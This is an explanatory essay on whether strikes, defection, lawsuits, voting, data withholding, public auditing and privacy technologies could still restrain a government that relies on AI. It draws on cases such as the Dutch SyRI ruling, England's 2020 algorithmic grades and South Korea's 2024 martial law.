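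The argument is persuasive if machines do nearly all the work and policing, stay loyal to the ruler and face no comparable rival. No country meets these conditions. In July 2024 Bangladesh's government killed hundreds of protesters, and public anger still forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee in August. The argument also mostly concerns force and economic pressure, while many forms of resistance depend on other things.

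| Form of resistance | What it depends on | What AI could remove | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Work that others can't quickly take over | Most of that work | A few jobs that keep power and data centres running |
| Mass protest | Large numbers and hesitant police | Surprise, and the need for many police | A public sign of how many people object |
| Defection | Soldiers and officials with a choice | Most of their posts | People who command and repair the machines |
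| Tax refusal | A state that needs the money and is slow to collect it | The delay, and perhaps the need | Very little |
| Litigation | Courts that the government obeys | Officials who can explain a decision | Rulings that stop a whole system |
| Voting | A fair count and a real choice | Voters' independent sources of information | A way to remove rulers without force |
| Withholding data | Facts the state can't learn elsewhere | Most of those gaps | Privacy for things nobody has recorded |
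| Refusal by engineers and firms | Skills and products the state can't replace | The need for many engineers | A few suppliers of chips and models |

### Strikes, crowds and soldiers

*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) reports that Chenoweth's research suggests strikes and boycotts often weaken a government more than huge demonstrations do. Citizens would therefore lose an important form of resistance if strikes stopped working. A strike by a third of workers reduces a country's output by 20% if workers produce 60% of that output, but by only about 3% if they produce 10%.

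Some workers have much more influence than their share of output suggests. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus, and the government closed all but three checkpoints. Technicians who keep data centres powered and cooled might have similar influence. But a government can replace or pay off a small group more easily than a whole workforce. In 1981, US President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, while supervisors and military controllers kept planes flying.

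The Chinese studies suggest that protest is already harder where the police have good facial recognition. But a crowd that could no longer frighten the police would still show other citizens that they were not alone in their anger. AI may also help people organise. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, says that AI tools might let the majority coordinate more quickly than ever before, but warns that people planning a coup could use the same tools.

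Defection is probably the biggest loss, because so many past revolutions depended on it. It can spread in a chain, a process the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in general form in 1978. Suppose an army has 100 soldiers. The first will desert on his own, the second will desert if one other soldier has, the third if two have, and so on. The first desertion then leads to 99 more. Now suppose a drone replaces the fourth soldier, who would have deserted after three others. The first three still desert, but the fifth is waiting for four desertions and sees only three, so the chain stops and the remaining 96 soldiers stay with the government.

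Real soldiers don't follow such a neat pattern, and a shock can restart the desertions. If a massacre made one of the most loyal soldiers desert as well, the fifth soldier would see four desertions and leave, and nearly everyone else would follow. But the example shows that automating only part of its army might make a government much safer from a mutiny. The people who command, repair and update the machines could still refuse orders, though a ruler can choose a few hundred technicians more carefully than an army of conscripts.

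### Taxes and data

Tax refusal works best when collection is slow. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government extended a flat-rate local tax, known as the poll tax, from Scotland to England and Wales. Millions of people did not pay, and councils had to take them to court. A court that heard 200 cases a day would need 500 days to deal with 100,000 of them. There were also riots, and Conservative politicians feared losing their seats. The government announced in 1991 that it would abolish the tax. Software that took unpaid tax directly from bank accounts would remove the court delays, and a government with a large income from AI might not need the money.

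West Germans successfully withheld data in the 1980s. Opponents of a national census planned for 1983 called for a boycott and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court suspended the census, then struck down parts of the law behind it. Its judgment established people's right to decide how others use their personal data. The government had to follow stricter rules when it held the census in 1987.

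A boycott like that has less effect when the state already has the answers. Germany's 2011 census relied mostly on existing registers and questioned only about a tenth of the population. Other people can also reveal what someone tries to hide. Suppose your number is in 150 people's address books, and each owner has a 2% chance of sharing theirs with the government. The chance that at least one of them does so is

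1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

Withholding data therefore works better when people agree to do it together, or when the law bans collecting the data, than when individuals do it on their own. It also works better for things that nobody has written down, such as a conversation in a park.

### Courts, votes and suppliers

A handful of people with no economic power can bring a lawsuit, and a judge's order can stop a system that affects millions. But the order works only if the government obeys it, and officials who would once have refused to defy a court may no longer be there. Judges may also find it harder to question a program than an official, and Hadshar asks how a supreme court will analyse information in ten or twenty years. If the court relied on the government's own AI, it could lose much of its independence without any change in the law.

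Hadshar expects elections to continue in countries like the United States, but thinks they could stop deciding much. In her hypothetical example, party officials use biased AI systems to help choose candidates, so the candidates suit the large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the best state payments. They are content because they are getting richer, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment. The scenario depends on no serious party campaigning against the arrangement. Voting would still be valuable because it can remove a government without violence or much sacrifice, as long as votes are counted honestly.

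Engineers and companies can refuse to supply the state. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The Pentagon also found it could manage without Anthropic's models. Such refusals can delay a government and draw attention to its plans, but they stop it only if every capable supplier refuses. As AI takes over more programming, companies will also have fewer employees whose objections they need to worry about.

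Makers of the most advanced chips are harder to replace because there are few of them. A government that imports its chips and models depends on foreign firms for replacements and updates. Those firms and the states that regulate them therefore have influence over the government, but they may use it for purposes unrelated to its citizens' freedom.

### Three systems that citizens stopped

Citizens have already made governments withdraw algorithms. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and officials used it mainly in poorer districts. Privacy groups and a trade union federation sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges could not check how SyRI calculated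 risk because the government had not disclosed it, and they counted this against the government.

The case was winnable because the court could strike down the legal basis for the whole system. Organisations could also sue in the public interest, so nobody had to wait for a false accusation and then appeal alone, as the parents in the childcare scandal did. The government did not appeal the ruling. But the court had accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, that lets agencies combine data in partnerships.

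In 2020, pupils in England got an algorithm's grades overturned by putting pressure on politicians. The government had cancelled exams because of Covid, and the regulator, Ofqual, used the algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. It relied partly on each school's past results, which disadvantaged able pupils at weaker schools. Nearly 40% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and four days after the results came out, the government let them have the teachers' grades instead.

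These pupils had no work to withhold, but they all got their results on the same day and could compare them, so the problem was quickly obvious. Most of them were 18 and could vote, as could their parents, many of whom supported the governing party. The government also had another set of grades ready. Robodebt's victims had none of these advantages, since their letters arrived separately and few politicians expected to lose office over the letters.

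In 2025 residents of Austin, Texas, ended a trial of cameras that automatically read number plates. They and civil rights groups feared that immigration officers could obtain the records. In June the city manager withdrew a proposal to extend the programme before the council could vote on it. The trial had an end date, so opponents only had to prevent a renewal.

In all three cases, the authorities could give up the system without risking their own survival, and courts or voters could penalize them for keeping it. A ruler who relied on surveillance to stay in power would have much more to lose by switching it off. These cases are therefore good evidence about resisting government algorithms in a democracy, but weak evidence about resisting an AI-run dictatorship.

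### Refusal and public auditing

Some researchers think people should challenge whether a government needs an algorithm at all. James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, argue that two common alternatives, giving more people access to digital services and making algorithms more transparent, can both leave an unjust system in place. Their example is New York's street kiosks, which offered free wi-fi in poorer areas but, according to one critic, really existed to collect and sell users' data.

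The SyRI lawsuit was a refusal in this sense, because the plaintiffs wanted the court to end the system and would not have accepted a more accurate version. Refusal is harder when people depend on what a system provides, so James and colleagues treat refusal as a way to open up alternatives, such as a different kind of welfare service.

Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, suggest judging any method of resisting AI by whose consent it needs, whether ordinary people have the knowledge and resources to use it, whether it works in time to prevent harm, and how much risk it involves. Many respected methods need the consent of the system's owner. An audit, for example, may prove that a system is biased, but the owner still has to act on the finding. Organising is stronger in this respect because the people affected can do it without the owner's agreement.

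Public auditing can still find problems that experts miss. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied cases in which ordinary users noticed a fault and tested it together. Twitter had checked its image-cropping software for bias before using it, but users found that it tended to focus on white faces and crop out Black ones. In another case, a company spent months looking for racial and gender bias in software that described pictures, but learned only after releasing it that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

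These were company products, which anyone could test by uploading another picture. A person who receives a benefits decision usually can't submit a second claim to see what happens. Public auditing of government systems therefore depends on people being able to pool their results, as the English pupils did, or on a law that gives auditors access. It also depends on the people responsible for the system fearing bad publicity.

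### Technical protection for citizens

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues propose more research on technology that protects citizens, including work on privacy, on explaining AI decisions, and on tools individuals can use against surveillance.

Their main privacy proposal is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about one person. A method M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

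P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less difference anyone's record can make. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have joined a protest, and software reports each person's true answer three times in four and the opposite answer otherwise. Here e^ε is 3. If 30% of people have joined a protest, about 40% of the reported answers will be yes, and researchers can work out the true figure from that. But a person whose reported answer is yes has only a 56% chance of having joined one.

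Differential privacy would be useful to a health ministry that wants statistics, but a police force that wants names would not use it. Barez and colleagues accept that it can't stop a government from making people install cameras, and that strong privacy protection makes results less accurate. It mostly helps where a law requires it and somebody can check that officials comply.

Explanations of an AI system's decisions have a similar weakness. They could help a court establish that the system had relied on nationality, as the Dutch childcare model did. But dishonest officials could disclose only the parts that made the system look good, and could ignore a court they didn't fear.

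The third kind of protection doesn't need the government's consent. It includes tools that disguise faces from recognition software or hide patterns in internet traffic. Barez and colleagues warn that such tools can start an arms race, that platforms may ban them, and that disadvantaged people may benefit least. In 2021 Evani Radiya-Dixit, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that photographs altered to defeat one generation of facial recognition can fail against the next, and people can't change pictures that somebody has already collected.

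Barez and colleagues reply that protection doesn't have to be perfect. Less accurate surveillance makes repression more expensive and can create doubt in court. They point to the encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor, cheap tools that in their view shifted power towards citizens. Their argument is plausible for a journalist protecting a source but less convincing for a mass movement, which has to recruit strangers in public. They propose research more than they report results, and one gap they identify is the lack of measurements of how widely such safeguards are used.

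### When resistance teaches the system

Resistance can also make a government better at preventing resistance. The police learn from each protest who came, how they travelled and what they wrote beforehand. Suppose a new tactic has a 40% chance of working the first time, and the chance halves with each use as the software learns. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then about 60%, compared with 92% if every attempt had a 40% chance. The first attempt accounts for 40 of those 60 percentage points.

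This is a good reason to expect individual tricks to stop working over time, but it doesn't make resistance pointless. Large uprisings are rare, so software has few examples to learn from, and the next one may differ from them. Movements also learn from experience. Some methods don't rely on surprise. A government can lose a lawsuit it knew about months in advance, and it can't avoid an election by predicting the result.

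Safeguards that people secure early may therefore matter more than tactics they adopt later. A legal barrier between tax records and the immigration service protects even people who have never thought about surveillance, and it still works after officials have studied it. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that a legislature or court could check the executive's actions. She admits that many safeguards shift power from one group to another. For example, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely, but it could help a government that wanted to abuse its position.

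Rulers can also remove safeguards, so people must still be able to defend them. South Korea showed how safeguards and resistance can work together. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution let a majority of the Assembly's members end martial law, but they first had to get into the building. Citizens gathered outside and obstructed the troops, some members climbed over the fence, and 190 of them voted unanimously to lift the order. Yoon gave way within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it credited the citizens' resistance and the reluctance of soldiers and police to carry out their orders. If machines had guarded the building instead, they might have kept the members out.
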